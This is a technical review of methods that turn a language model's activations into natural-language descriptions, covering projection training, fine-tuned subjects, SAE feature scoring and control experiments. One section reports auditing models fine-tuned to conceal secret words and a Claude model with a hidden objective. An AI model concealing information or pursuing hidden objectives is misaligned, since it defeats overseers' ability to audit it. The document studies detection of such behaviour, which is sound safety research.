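As training changes the reader, the soft token that worked best for the original reader may no longer be the best. The argument for continuing to train the projection is that it can adapt to these changes.

Training the projection can also change the soft tokens alone, which a LoRA can't do as cleanly. Let $P$ be the projection matrix and $W$ one of the matrices in the reader's first layer. Leaving out normalisation, the reader computes $WPh$ from the activation $h$. Changing the projection by $\Delta P$ adds $W \Delta P\, h$. A LoRA changes $W$ to $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are its two thin matrices, and adds $BAPh$. The two additions could have the same effect on the soft token, but $BA$ also acts on every ordinary word in the prompt. So if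 the remaining problem is in how the activation enters the reader, the projection is the natural place to fix it.

The main risk is that the projection and the reader drift together. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(WM^{-1})(MPh) = WPh$$

The projection can therefore change its output in any way that the reader learns to undo, without affecting the loss. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the projection first produces the soft token $(3, 1)$ and later in training produces $(1, 3)$, while the reader learns to swap the two coordinates back. The descriptions stay the same, but the new projection doesn't work with the old reader. In practice, a LoRA can make only low-rank changes and the reader still has to process ordinary words, so a complete swap is unlikely, but smaller changes of this kind could easily happen.

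Checkpoints are harder to compare when the projection drifts during training. If two checkpoints describe the same activation differently, the soft token may have changed, or the reader may process it differently. Freezing the projection keeps the soft token the same, so only the reader can have changed. A projection that keeps training should at least be saved with its reader, because combining parts from different checkpoints may produce fluent but meaningless descriptions.

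Continued training could also strengthen the projection's built-in prior. If a projection trained to reproduce text is then trained on answers to questions, its constant part can start to push the reader towards common answers, whatever the activation contains. Freezing the projection would prevent this, but a LoRA can learn the same preference. UAV's tuned reader did fairly well on comprehension questions without any soft tokens.

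All of this is reasoning about what could happen. The available experiments test only parts of it.

### What the training results show

UAV's main recipe trains the projection in both stages, but more slowly in the second. In the first stage, the reader is frozen and the projection has a learning rate of 0.0003. In the second, the projection's rate drops to 0.00005, a sixth of what it was, while the LoRA trains at 0.0001. This is a sensible compromise if small changes to the projection help and large ones hurt, but the paper doesn't measure how far the projection moves.

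The warm-up stage seems to help, since answers got worse on every measure without it. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the comparison kept the second stage's settings. The randomly initialised projection was trained from scratch at a learning rate chosen for refining one that already worked, and it missed the first stage's roughly 357,000 training examples. The adapter-only transfer experiments also trained a new projection from scratch, but at a learning rate of 0.0005, which is ten times higher. A higher rate might have made the results without warm-up less poor.

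Adapter-only transfer tests whether a tuned reader can be reused. The researchers trained a projection and a LoRA for one subject model, froze the LoRA, and trained only a new projection for another subject. The reader was Qwen3-4B throughout:

| Subject model | What was trained for this subject | Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | Similarity in meaning (BERTScore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Projection and LoRA | 0.254 | 0.344 |
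| Qwen3-4B | Projection only; LoRA came from Llama | 0.260 | 0.347 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Projection and LoRA | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Projection only; LoRA came from Qwen | 0.257 | 0.346 |

Reusing the LoRA reduced performance slightly for Llama and not at all for Qwen. Much of what the reader learns about answering questions is therefore not specific to one subject model, and a new projection can learn to produce soft tokens that an existing reader can use.

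The small differences are harder to interpret. According to the appendix, the original run with Qwen3-4B reading its own activations used a rank-16 LoRA instead of the usual rank 64. If the table uses that run, the larger LoRA did better in both directions, so LoRA size could explain both Qwen's apparent gain from transfer and Llama's loss. Even with transfer, every new subject model and layer still needs its own projection.

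Fraser-Taliente and colleagues informally found a small gain from a learnable affine map. This is a different kind of evidence because an NLA reader's own weights also learn. It suggests that the projection still helps when the reader is fully tuned, as one would expect if the projection can correct the soft token without disturbing anything else. They don't quantify the gain or say whether the map kept learning throughout, so the result is weak support for continued training.

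Zhao and colleagues went furthest in training the projection and the reader together. Their preference training method, direct preference optimisation, measures changes relative to a frozen reference model. The reference contains frozen copies of both the projection and the reader, so the comparison limits how far the system's output moves but doesn't keep the soft tokens fixed. Each round uses the previous checkpoint as its reference, so changes can build up over several rounds.

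Besides producing the gains described earlier, this training made the reconstructions repetitive. With Qwen3-4B reading Llama's activations, the share of outputs in which at least half the four-token sequences were repeats rose from 1.5% after supervised training to 36.6% after four rounds. The reward probably contributed, since it scored whether another model could answer questions from the text and didn't penalise repetition. Because both parts were being trained, the result doesn't show whether the projection's drift also contributed.

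Models that connect images to text offer a precedent for training in stages. UAV took its MLP design from LLaVA and its Q-Former from BLIP-2, two such models from 2023. LLaVA first trains only a projection from image features to word embeddings, then trains the projection and the language model together, keeping the image encoder frozen throughout. BLIP-2 keeps the language model frozen and trains the Q-Former to supply it with usable inputs. After the first stage, both continue to train the part that connects the image encoder to the language model.

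The analogy with image models has limits. Image features come from a different kind of network, so the projection has to translate more than it does between two layers of one language model. The aims also differ. An image model that learns that bananas are usually yellow can use this prior to answer questions about photographs. A model that describes activations is harder to trust if it fills in likely details in the same way, because the user wants to know what this particular activation contains.

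### An experiment to compare the options

A controlled test would start every run from the same trained projection and the same untuned reader, then train on the same questions in three ways: training only a LoRA on the reader, training only the projection, and training both. It should tune the learning rate separately for each, since a rate that works well for one may work poorly for another. It should also repeat the LoRA-only run with a larger LoRA, because freezing the projection can remove most of the trainable parameters, as it would in UAV, where the projection has 241 million and the LoRA 132 million.

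Accuracy on held-out questions would show whether continued training is worthwhile. Three more measurements would help to explain the result:

1. **Prior.** Give the reader an activation from the wrong passage and count how often its answer is still correct. A higher rate means that the system relies more on likely answers.
2. **Drift.** Return the final projection to the original reader and measure how well the pair can still reproduce text. A large drop would mean that the projection now depends on the tuned reader.
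3. **Interchangeability.** Combine the projection from one random seed with the reader from another. If the projection keeps learning and the pairs stop working, the two parts have developed their own private conventions.

Another check needs no training. Anyone with UAV's checkpoints could put the first-stage projection in front of the final reader. If the answers were nearly as good as before, the second stage's changes to the projection would hardly matter. A poor result would be harder to interpret, because a reader trained with the frozen projection might have adapted to it.

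Until someone runs such a test, the safest choice for short descriptions is a frozen reader, which makes the second decision irrelevant. For questions, the safest choice is UAV's slow continued training, which has the best support, though mainly because it has been tried.

### Keeping gradients out of the subject model

The subject model should normally stay fixed, whatever happens to the other two parts. Its activation $h$ depends on its weights $\psi$, and the loss depends on $h$ through the soft token. If gradients flow all the way back, the chain rule gives

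$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \psi} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial \psi}$$

An optimiser that uses this gradient can lower the loss by changing the activation instead of improving the description. For example, the subject could learn to make "backpropagation" stand out more at layer 19 whenever that was the label. The description would become more accurate, but it would describe a state that training had created.

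An NLA's loss measures how well the second model rebuilds the activation. If training could change the subject model, an even simpler way to lower this loss without improving the descriptions would be to make every activation identical. The second model could then rebuild them all perfectly from any text.

To prevent this, the activation has to enter training as a constant, which in code means detaching it from the computation that produced it. If the subject and the reader share weights and the activations are recomputed during training, the LoRA also has to be off whenever the model acts as the subject. Otherwise, each update changes the next activation, even though no gradient passes through it.

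Storing the activations in advance, as UAV does, avoids both problems. A vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes at 16-bit precision, so one activation for each of UAV's 245,000 question passages would take about 2 gigabytes.

There are reasons to make an exception and train the subject model itself. Pepper and colleagues suggest training models to report accurately on their own computations by rewarding reports that match what happens inside them. This would deliberately change the subject model, and researchers would need evidence that it had learned to report its states rather than just acquired states that are easier to report.

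### Reading a subject model after fine-tuning

People often want to inspect a model that has been fine-tuned since its reader was trained. Training a new reader for every version would be expensive, so it matters how long an old reader remains useful.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for four open models. For each model, they used 20 versions fine-tuned with a LoRA to conceal a secret word. They passed these versions' activations through the unchanged NLA and measured the FVE, which scores how well the second model rebuilds the activations from the descriptions.

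They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved each activation:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\text{MSE}(h_{\text{tuned}},\, h_{\text{original}})}{\sigma^2}$$

MSE is the mean squared error after both vectors have been scaled to the same length, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the original model's activations on neutral prompts. A shift of 0 means that nothing changed. A shift of 1 means that fine-tuning moved the activation about as far as activations for neutral prompts typically vary. The secret-word prompts below were chosen to bring out the fine-tuned behaviour:

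| Subject model | Shift, secret-word prompts | Change in FVE | Shift, neutral prompts | Change in FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | 0.088 | +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | 0.097 | +0.045 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | 0.101 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | 0.177 | −0.075 |

The old NLAs worked about as well as before on the Qwen and Gemma versions, but the one for Llama did much worse on the secret-word prompts. Llama had the largest shifts and also lost more FVE for a shift of a given size. Its FVE was still comparable to the original Qwen model's, because the larger models started with higher FVE.

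The type of fine-tuning also matters. Three Qwen versions trained on harmful advice, and one given a more conversational tone, showed no significant change in FVE. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code, was so different that the old NLA was unusable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw good transfer between versions of Claude, including from a fine-tuned version back to the pretrained model, but they didn't study it carefully.

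A stable FVE doesn't prove that the descriptions mention what fine-tuning changed. On neutral prompts, Qwen's activations moved by only 0.088. If an NLA's descriptions left out this change entirely and matched the original activation instead, its FVE would fall by roughly 0.088, assuming the errors are unrelated. The NLA could therefore keep most of its score while missing what an auditor wanted to find. The same rough calculation is more encouraging where the shift is large. Leaving out the change in Gemma-3-27B on secret-word prompts would lower FVE by about 0.5, but the actual drop was less than a tenth of that. Even Llama's FVE fell by less than half of its shift.

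*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* provides more direct evidence by testing unchanged NLAs on versions of the same four models trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions contained the concealed word at 14% to 27% of token positions. On text that was identical for all three versions of a model, they named that version's own word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. The prompts contained none of the three words, so the difference must have come from the activations. An unchanged NLA can therefore describe new information in a lightly fine-tuned model's activations, though most of its descriptions won't mention it.

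Learned projections may transfer similarly, but there is less evidence for this. The Llama Scope SAEs were trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, and Pepper and colleagues successfully used their features with the chat version. This suggests that many directions keep their meaning through instruction tuning, but it doesn't show whether a projection trained before fine-tuning still works on activations collected afterwards.

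Before relying on an old reader, a user can run the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and compute the shift. Some of the prompts should bring out the new behaviour, because shifts on these were three to five times as large as on neutral ones. No threshold is reliable for every model. The reader for Gemma-3-27B still worked at a shift of 0.5, while the one for Llama had serious problems at 0.7. A large shift is a reason to test the reader on a few facts already known about the fine-tuned model, and to retrain it if it gets them wrong. After extensive further training, as with Qwen2.5-Coder, retraining is the sensible default.

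A first attempt at retraining for a fine-tuned model could keep the old reader and train only a new projection, as adapter-only transfer does for a new subject model. This would take little compute. UAV's experiments used different models rather than versions of one model. Two versions should be easier to connect, but that is an extrapolation.

Another option is to continue training the reader. Blasi Núñez and colleagues did this for a more specific task, describing how a fine-tuned model's activations differ from those of the original model. They used reinforcement learning with a bonus for naming the secret word, training on six words and testing on seven others. The share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B, where the reader still missed words that the original NLA had hardly ever found. Gemma's training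 data was more limited, which may explain part of the difference.

The additional training also changed what the descriptions were about. Qwen's reader became better at naming the secret but used words about hints and concealment less often, by 9 percentage points on average and by 56 at one token position. An auditor who compared descriptions from before and after retraining could mistake this shift for a change in the subject model.

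A new reader can also start as a copy of the fine-tuned subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when they investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. The subject had been trained on documents about that objective and the NLA had not, yet the NLA's descriptions sometimes mentioned those documents. Starting from the subject's weights gives the reader knowledge it may need to recognise what an activation represents, but a correct statement could then come from that knowledge rather than from the activation. To find out what fine-tuning changed, it is therefore better to use one fixed reader for both versions of the subject, provided it still works on the newer one.

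## Scoring the descriptions and what the scores show

A low training loss doesn't guarantee good descriptions, so researchers also score what the model writes. How they do this depends on the kind of vector. For an SAE feature, they can compute exactly which texts activate it and compare these with the description. For a topic vector, they already know the right answer. For an ordinary activation, they have neither a set of activating texts nor a known answer, so they usually check whether the description contains a fact that they already expect the activation to encode.

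### Generation scoring

Generation scoring uses a description as an instruction for writing new texts, then checks whether those texts activate the feature. Pepper and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. They ask the subject model, in an ordinary prompt, for a very short conversation that exhibits the description.
2. A program puts the reply into the model's chat format.
3. The model processes the conversation, and the SAE computes the feature's activation at every token except the first, where Llama Scope features often activate spuriously.
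4. The conversation is a hit if the feature is active at any token, however weakly.

The hit rate is the share of conversations that are hits, usually out of ten.

Feature 41101, the event-handling feature from earlier, shows that the test can distinguish a broad label from a specific one. Its existing label, "The assistant should complete a code snippet", also fits conversations about loops or database queries. Few conversations that fit the label involve events, so its hit rate is only 2%. The projection wasn't trained on this feature, but its descriptions had hit rates of 98% to 100%. One of them was "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", and a conversation written from it almost has to contain event-handling code.

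The projection trained on capitalised labels gives more information about the same feature. At scale 0.5, it produced a generic description of explaining a new concept. At 1.3 and 2.1, it named event handling and callbacks, and at 5.5 it described the preposition "on" or "at". Pepper and colleagues regard the last description as degraded, but it may be a clue to what activates the feature, because the names of many event handlers, such as `onClick`, begin with "on". Code for event handling tends to contain "on", so a hit rate of 100% doesn't show whether the topic or "on" itself activates the feature.

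Some features are active on so many texts that almost any description gets hits. At scale 0.5, where the capitalised descriptions were mostly generic, the average hit rate was still 12.6%, which is a rough floor for judging other results.

### Detection scoring

Detection scoring works in the other direction. A judge model reads a description and a set of existing texts, and predicts which texts activate the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that including texts that don't activate the feature makes the test sensitive to two kinds of error. Precision is the share of the judge's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of activating texts that the judge finds. The F1 score combines them:

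$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose 10 texts activate the feature and 10 don't. If the judge accepts 8 of the activating texts and 4 of the others, precision is 0.67, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.73. Accepting all 20 would give an F1 of 0.67, so with an even split, a score in the low 0.70s is only slightly better than accepting every text.

The judge only has to classify whole texts, so a description can score well without identifying the word that activates the feature. A description that is too broad can also score well. For example, if most of the non-activating texts have nothing to do with programming, "code" may be enough to pick out the activating ones.

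*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes two corrections for labels that fit many features. The simpler one divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share it. In one public set, this would divide the score of "plural nouns" by 101. It would divide the score of feature 41101's label by 51, which is too large a penalty for its vagueness, since the label is at least true of code.

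The second correction, discrimination scoring, first finds the feature's neighbours, which are the features active on the most similar sets of texts. It then draws pairs of texts that should separate the feature from each neighbour, and counts how often the judge rates the feature's own text as the better match for the label. For feature 41101, the neighbours would probably be other code features, so a label about completing code would do little better than guessing.

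### Why the two tests prefer different descriptions

Pepper and colleagues looked for features of Llama-3.3-70B on which the two tests disagreed most about the best description. Three examples:

| Feature | Preferred by detection | F1 | Hit rate | Preferred by generation | F1 | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6342 | "Technical code documentation and explanatory text" | 0.86 | 0% | "A CMake variable that holds the path to a library or executable" | 0.00 | 100% |
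| 6603 | "Technical and historical explanations of software and technology" | 0.86 | 0% | "Windows operating system release history and timeline" | 0.00 | 100% |
| 10243 | "Syntactic formatting patterns in programming languages" | 0.95 | 0% | "SIMD instruction patterns in assembly code" | 0.17 | 100% |

They explain this by saying that a feature has a core of concepts that activate it strongly and a periphery that activates it less reliably. A broad description helps a judge recognise peripheral texts, but a narrow one is better for writing new texts because it directs the writer to the core concepts.

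This is plausible, but an F1 of zero means that the judge accepted none of the activating texts. Apparently those texts weren't recognisably about Windows releases, so anyone who relied on that description would be wrong about when the feature is active. The broad description has the opposite problem. Neither describes the feature well by itself, though these are among the most extreme cases in a set of 1,000 features.

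The best injection scale also differs between the tests. Among the 20 largest disagreements for each of two projections, the description that scored best on generation came from a higher scale than the one that scored best on detection in 17 cases. For the scalar affine projection, the median scale was 2.1 for generation and 0.8 for detection. This fits the balance described earlier, in which the bias dominates at low scales and the activation at high ones.

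Pepper and colleagues therefore choose a separate description for each test. In their tables, a projection's hit rate and F1 score often come from different descriptions of the same feature, so a user who needs a single description may not get both scores from it.

### The bias from picking the best of six

Each method gets six candidate descriptions per feature. With a projection, these come from six injection scales. The existing labels provide two baselines, one with six copies of the label and one with the label plus five paraphrases.

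Using the same ten texts to choose a candidate and to report its score will make the winner's score too high. Suppose six candidates each have a true hit rate of 50%. By chance, some will get more than five hits out of ten, and the highest of the six scores will average about 70%. The inflation is largest when the candidates are equally good, because then chance alone determines which one wins. It disappears for candidates that always or never activate the feature.

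The remedy is to choose the best label on one set of texts and report its score on a fresh set. If the six candidates are copies of one label, the reported score is then an unbiased estimate of that label's hit rate, whichever copy is chosen.

The first version of Pepper and colleagues' paper reported the best first-round score, while the published version rescored the winner. Their main result for Llama-3.3-70B changed from 71% against 63% to 70% against 50%:

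| Hit rate at 70B | First version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained projection | 71.4% | 69.7% |
| Existing label plus five paraphrases | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Six copies of the existing label | 54.8% | 50.0% |
| Untrained injection | 49.1% | 48.1% |

Most of the apparent improvement comes from changing the baseline from paraphrased labels, which scored 63%, to the label alone, which scored 50%. Against paraphrased labels, the projection's lead grew only from 8.0 to 9.3 points. Rescoring lowered the baselines' scores more than the projection's, and it lowered the copies' scores most.

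The best form of projection changed from scalar affine to one with an added rank-16 term, whose score rose from 68.3% to 69.7%. Removing an upward bias shouldn't raise a score, so chance or another change in the procedure must also have contributed. The standard errors are about 1.3 points, so the ranking of the two forms is uncertain.

Rescoring affected the conclusion more at 8B. On Goodfire features, the projection scored 62.8% and paraphrased labels scored 62.2% in the first version, which is a tie. The published scores are 59.2% and 56.1%, which give the projection a small but statistically significant lead.

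### Results on SAE features

These are the published results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is the share of Wikipedia topics identified correctly:

| Source of the descriptions | Llama Scope hit rate | Llama Scope F1 | Goodfire hit rate | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Llama Scope, scalar affine | 46.1% | 0.706 | 52.1% | 8.7% |
| Trained on Llama Scope, plus low rank | 44.6% | 0.722 | 42.1% | 0.8% |
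| Trained on Goodfire, scalar affine | 47.6% | 0.677 | 59.2% | 8.4% |
| Trained on Goodfire, plus low rank | 43.6% | 0.677 | 55.2% | 2.8% |
| Trained on topics, scalar affine | 39.3% | 0.519 | 47.0% | 79.4% |
| Trained on topics, full matrix | 22.1% | 0.362 | 32.0% | 93.7% |
| Untrained injection | 30.1% | 0.577 | 36.4% | 1.3% |
| Existing label, six copies | 36.6% | 0.722 | 50.8% | – |
| Existing label plus five paraphrases | 41.1% | 0.712 | 56.1% | – |

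On generation scoring, the best projections beat both baselines on both sets of features. On detection scoring, the best one only ties the existing labels. The labels have an advantage on detection because they come from texts that activated the feature, while the projection receives only a direction.

Ordinary regression shows why a projection can beat its training labels, much as a fitted line can beat the noisy points around it. Suppose $n$ labels each contain random error with variance $\sigma^2$, and a model with $p$ parameters can represent the true relationship. The average squared errors are then

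$$\text{raw labels: } \sigma^2, \qquad \text{fitted values: } \frac{p}{n}\,\sigma^2$$

Comparing a projection to ordinary regression helps to explain why a scalar affine projection, with about 4,000 parameters and 45,000 labels, can't memorise a vague label for one feature. The comparison is inexact, because a projection's labels are text and a language model comes between its output and the loss.

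The projection also doesn't have to learn what event handling is, because the frozen model already contains that information. Even without training, one of the model's descriptions of feature 41101 was about detecting and reporting events. The projection mainly has to learn from the training labels how to present a vector so that the model can use this information.

Part of the advantage comes from testing six candidates against the SAE. The capitalised projection had a hit rate of 42.8% at its best single scale and 60.7% when the best of six scales was chosen for each feature and rescored. The existing labels score about 51% without any such selection. At 8B, a projection used at one fixed scale may therefore give worse labels than the ones it learned from, at least by this measure. Selecting this way is reasonable when labelling an SAE, where the test can be run, but it isn't possible for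 an ordinary activation.

Paraphrases only partly control for this, because they change the wording of a label, whereas changing the scale can also make a description more specific. Six labels written independently from different activating texts would be a fairer comparison.

The advantage over paraphrased labels is also absent on Gemma-2-9B. In the first version's scores, the best projection had a hit rate of 42.5%, compared with 43.2% for paraphrased labels and 39.7% for copies. Training clearly helped, since untrained injection had a hit rate of 31.4%.

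The agreement scores that Meng and colleagues report instead measure whether a judge thinks a new description matches the existing label. Their best reader, at layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, reached 52.3% on ordinary test features and 80.5% on a small set of features with especially good labels. Agreement was lower at later layers. At layer 53 it was 26.7% on the ordinary set, though that reader was trained on half as much data.

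Agreement with the label is easy to measure, but a description gets no credit for being better than the label. A correct description of feature 41101 might count as a disagreement. In Meng and colleagues' data, one feature is labeled as being about lasting and eternal states, while their reader answered "forever". The reader's answer was more precise, because the word that activated the feature most strongly was always "forever". Meng and colleagues therefore say that agreement doesn't establish correctness.

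### Identifying topics

A description of a topic vector succeeds if it is closer in meaning to the right topic than to any of the other 50,000 or so. Pepper and colleagues represent each topic by its title and full set of labels, so that the wording of a description matters less.

The 93.7% in the table comes from using the correct topic to choose the best of six descriptions. Rescoring doesn't help, because a description's nearest topic is the same in every run. The fairer estimate for a user who doesn't know the topic is 82.9%, the share of held-out topics that the full matrix identified using only the scale from training. Untrained injection identified 0.04%.

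The results transfer poorly between topics and features. The full matrix trained on topics does worse than untrained injection on every SAE measure in the table. The scalar affine version transfers better but also has a lower F1 than untrained injection, perhaps because its descriptions tend to name a specific subject when the feature covers a broad category.

Scalar affine projections trained on SAE features rarely identify the exact topic, but they recover the general subject fairly often, placing the correct topic among the nearest 100 in 43% to 45% of cases, compared with 17% for untrained injection. Adding a low-rank term to the Llama Scope projection reduced this rate to 13%, so the larger projection transferred worse than untrained injection.

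### The two-step test

The statements with an unstated intermediate name, such as Plato, test projections on ordinary activations. Pepper and colleagues sampled 500 statements for which Llama-3.1-8B could answer both the full question and its first step, such as who wrote *The Republic*. The model had to answer immediately, so it couldn't write out "Plato" first. The results therefore apply only to facts that the model knows and can combine without writing out its reasoning.

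For each statement, they took activations from 32 layers and 20 token positions, and sampled 10 descriptions of each. They counted a success if the intermediate name, or an accepted alternative, appeared in any of the 6,400 descriptions:

| Method | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Projection trained on topics | 455 | 91.0% |
| Probes | 428 | 85.6% |
| Projection trained on SAE features | 332 | 66.4% |
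| Untrained injection | 282 | 56.4% |

Only two statements worked with untrained injection but not with the topic-trained projection. On the 280 statements where both methods worked, the name appeared in 4.26% of the descriptions from the projection and 0.38% of those from untrained injection.

Pooling so many descriptions makes success much easier. If each description has an independent probability $p$ of containing the name, the probability that at least one of $n$ does is

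$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each of 6,400 descriptions has a 1 in 2,000 chance of giving the name, there is a 96% chance that at least one will. Real descriptions aren't independent, but the formula shows why untrained injection can succeed on more than half the statements while almost never giving the name. Pooling also hides much of the projection's advantage, since 273 mentions and 24 mentions both count as one success.

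The 4% figure is also flawed because it includes early layers and positions where the model may not yet have computed the name. The single-layer results given earlier, 73% for the projection and 67% for the best probe, are a better comparison of the methods when the user knows which layer to read.

A user who doesn't know the answer will find it harder to tell which few descriptions contain it. Counting how often each name appears would help if wrong names appear less often than the right one. Searching each statement's descriptions for the intermediate names of other statements would show how many matches are coincidences. This control would matter most for untrained injection, where a success may depend on very few descriptions.

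### Larger models

Pepper and colleagues also tested whether larger models describe their activations better. They used the four Qwen-2.5 models described earlier, each with one full matrix shared across its middle layers.

Larger models know more about the topics, so some improvement would be expected anyway. As a control, each model was also given the topic in words and asked to describe it without using its name or any obvious synonyms, as in the party game Taboo. The same retrieval test scored these descriptions. Averaged over the layers, the projection's score rose with every increase in model size, and faster than the Taboo score.

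The Taboo score is meant as a ceiling on what the projection could achieve, but it isn't a strict one. The Taboo prompt forbids the topic's name, while a description from an activation can include it, and the name makes the right topic much easier to retrieve. A smaller gap between the two scores therefore doesn't directly measure how much information the projection still misses.

The trend also depends on averaging over layers. At their best layers, the 32B model identified 32.3% of topics and the 14B model 39.9%. Their residual streams have the same width, so their projections are the same size despite the difference in parameter count. The 32B model's best layer was also much earlier, 38% of the way through, compared with 63% to 73% for the others. Pepper and colleagues suggest that its later layers mostly refine the output.

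The size of the projection could explain part of the overall trend, because the widest model also has the largest projection matrix. Repeating the study with the same number of learned parameters for every model would help separate the two effects.

### Answering questions about short passages

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* compares UAV with four earlier methods on 1,500 questions about short passages. As in UAV's component tests, the reader never gets the passage. The answers are scored automatically with ROUGE-L and BERTScore. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, even if other words come between them. It then combines the fraction of the answer and the fraction of the reference that this sequence covers. BERTScore compares the meanings of the words in context. Its values include negative numbers, so it was probably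 rescaled to make unrelated texts score around zero.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, ROUGE-L | Qwen3-4B, BERTScore | Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-L | Llama-3.1-8B, BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV, model reads itself | 0.254 | 0.344 | 0.286 | 0.379 |
| Activation oracle | 0.198 | 0.234 | 0.273 | 0.362 |
| LatentQA | 0.235 | 0.327 | 0.285 | 0.370 |
| SelfIE | 0.064 | −0.199 | 0.066 | −0.136 |
| Patchscopes | 0.065 | −0.190 | 0.071 | −0.147 |

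All three trained methods score far higher than SelfIE and Patchscopes, which are untrained. The untrained methods may lose some points because of their style, since a long answer overlaps little with a short reference even when it contains the right fact.

The differences among the trained methods are smaller. On Qwen3-4B, UAV led the activation oracle in BERTScore by 0.110 (95% confidence interval 0.097 to 0.124). Much of that lead came from factual questions, where UAV scored 0.374 and the oracle 0.158. UAV led LatentQA by only 0.017 (0.007 to 0.026) and had the better answer on 52.9% of questions. On Llama, the three methods scored similarly.

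UAV was also trained on questions from the same sources as the test questions, which would favour it over a method trained on other data. The comparison is good evidence that training helps with this task, but weak evidence that a learned projection is better than the fixed injection rules of LatentQA and activation oracles.

The automatic scores also say little about how often an answer is right. UAV's designers had two language models compare 50 of its answers for each type of question with the original passages. Each judge gave one score from 0 to 5 for the topic and another for the details. These are the shares that scored at least 3:

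| Type of question | Topic | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 64–70% | 24–30% |
| Comprehension | 40–54% | 24–26% |
| Summary | 8–16% | 4–6% |

The ranges show the results from the two judges. UAV often recovered the general subject of a factual passage but usually got the details wrong. It did best on questions about people and places and worse on abstract concepts and the sentiment of tweets.

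One passage reported that Syria had withdrawn its security forces from several places in Lebanon. UAV's description was of Lebanese forces entering a refugee camp to keep out Palestinian refugees. The description shares "Lebanon" and "security forces" with the passage, so it can earn credit for overlap even though it gets both the country the forces belong to and their action wrong.

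## Checking that a description depends on the activation

The description of Lebanese forces entering a refugee camp was fluent and partly right, but its wording didn't show which parts came from the activation and which were likely filler. To tell them apart, researchers change or remove the activation and see what happens to the description.

### What a projection produces from a zero vector

The simplest test is to replace the activation with a vector of zeros, which leaves only the projection's bias. Pepper and colleagues did this with five projections and took the most likely answer from each:

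| Subject model | Training labels | Description of the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope features | "references to specific locations and their characteristics" |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Goodfire features | "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives" |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wikipedia topics | "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin" |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Wikipedia topics | "the 1960s British rock band that pioneered psychedelic rock" |
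| Qwen-2.5-14B | Wikipedia topics | "the 1976 outbreak of the Ebola virus in Zaire" |

With some randomness allowed, the topic-trained projection for Llama repeatedly produced topics from Russian culture, including Turgenev, Soviet filmmakers and émigré authors. The one for Qwen-2.5-7B tended to produce topics from music, and the one for Qwen-2.5-14B tended to produce topics from science and history.

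The topic-trained projections have the more misleading defaults, because a specific answer such as the composer of *Eugene Onegin* is easier to mistake for a discovery than a vague answer about locations. Their defaults are specific because each training label had to identify its topic uniquely. If the Llama projection describes a real activation as a Russian novelist, there is therefore reason to suspect that the description is a default.

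A zero vector is a suitable blank for contrastive vectors, which have the average activation subtracted, because zero then represents an average "Tell me about" prompt. For an ordinary activation, the average activation is a fairer substitute. NLAs and activation oracles divide the vector by its length, which is impossible for a zero vector, so they also need either the average activation or no injection at all.

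### Separating the bias from the activation

The projection trained on capitalised labels shows how the bias and the activation share the work. If $\hat{h}$ is the activation scaled to length one and $s$ is the injection scale, the soft token is $\alpha s \hat{h} + b$. Raising $s$ from 0.5 to 5.5 makes the activation's part eleven times longer and leaves the bias unchanged. Pepper and colleagues tested 1,000 features at each scale:

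| Injection scale | Descriptions in capitals | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100.0% | 12.6% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28.3% |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% |
| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% |

The capital letters in the descriptions must come from the projection's training, because the features have nothing to do with capitalization. Accuracy was highest at a scale of 2.1, where most descriptions were still in capitals, so a description can show this bias and still depend on the activation.

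Pepper and colleagues conclude that the bias encodes format and a prior, while the activation supplies the specific meaning. The zero-vector results show how much content that prior can include. The drop in accuracy at high scales suggests that the model needs the bias to describe the activation well, although a soft token whose norm is too large could cause the same drop.

### A list of controls

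*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* follows a good rule for choosing controls, which is that each should rule out one rival explanation. These are the most useful ones for a description:

| Control | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector or average activation | The description is generic or about something else | The same claim appears, so it may be the system's default |
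| Random vector of the usual length | The claim disappears | The claim remains, so almost any vector can produce it |
| Activation from another text or model | The description changes to fit the new source | The claim appears about as often as before |
| Untrained projection | The trained projection is right much more often | Both are right equally often, so training the projection added nothing |
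| No soft token | The reader is right much less often | The reader does as well from the prompt alone |
| Several injection scales | Neighbouring scales give the same meaning | The meaning jumps from one scale to the next |
| Several samples | Most samples contain the claim | Each sample makes a different claim |

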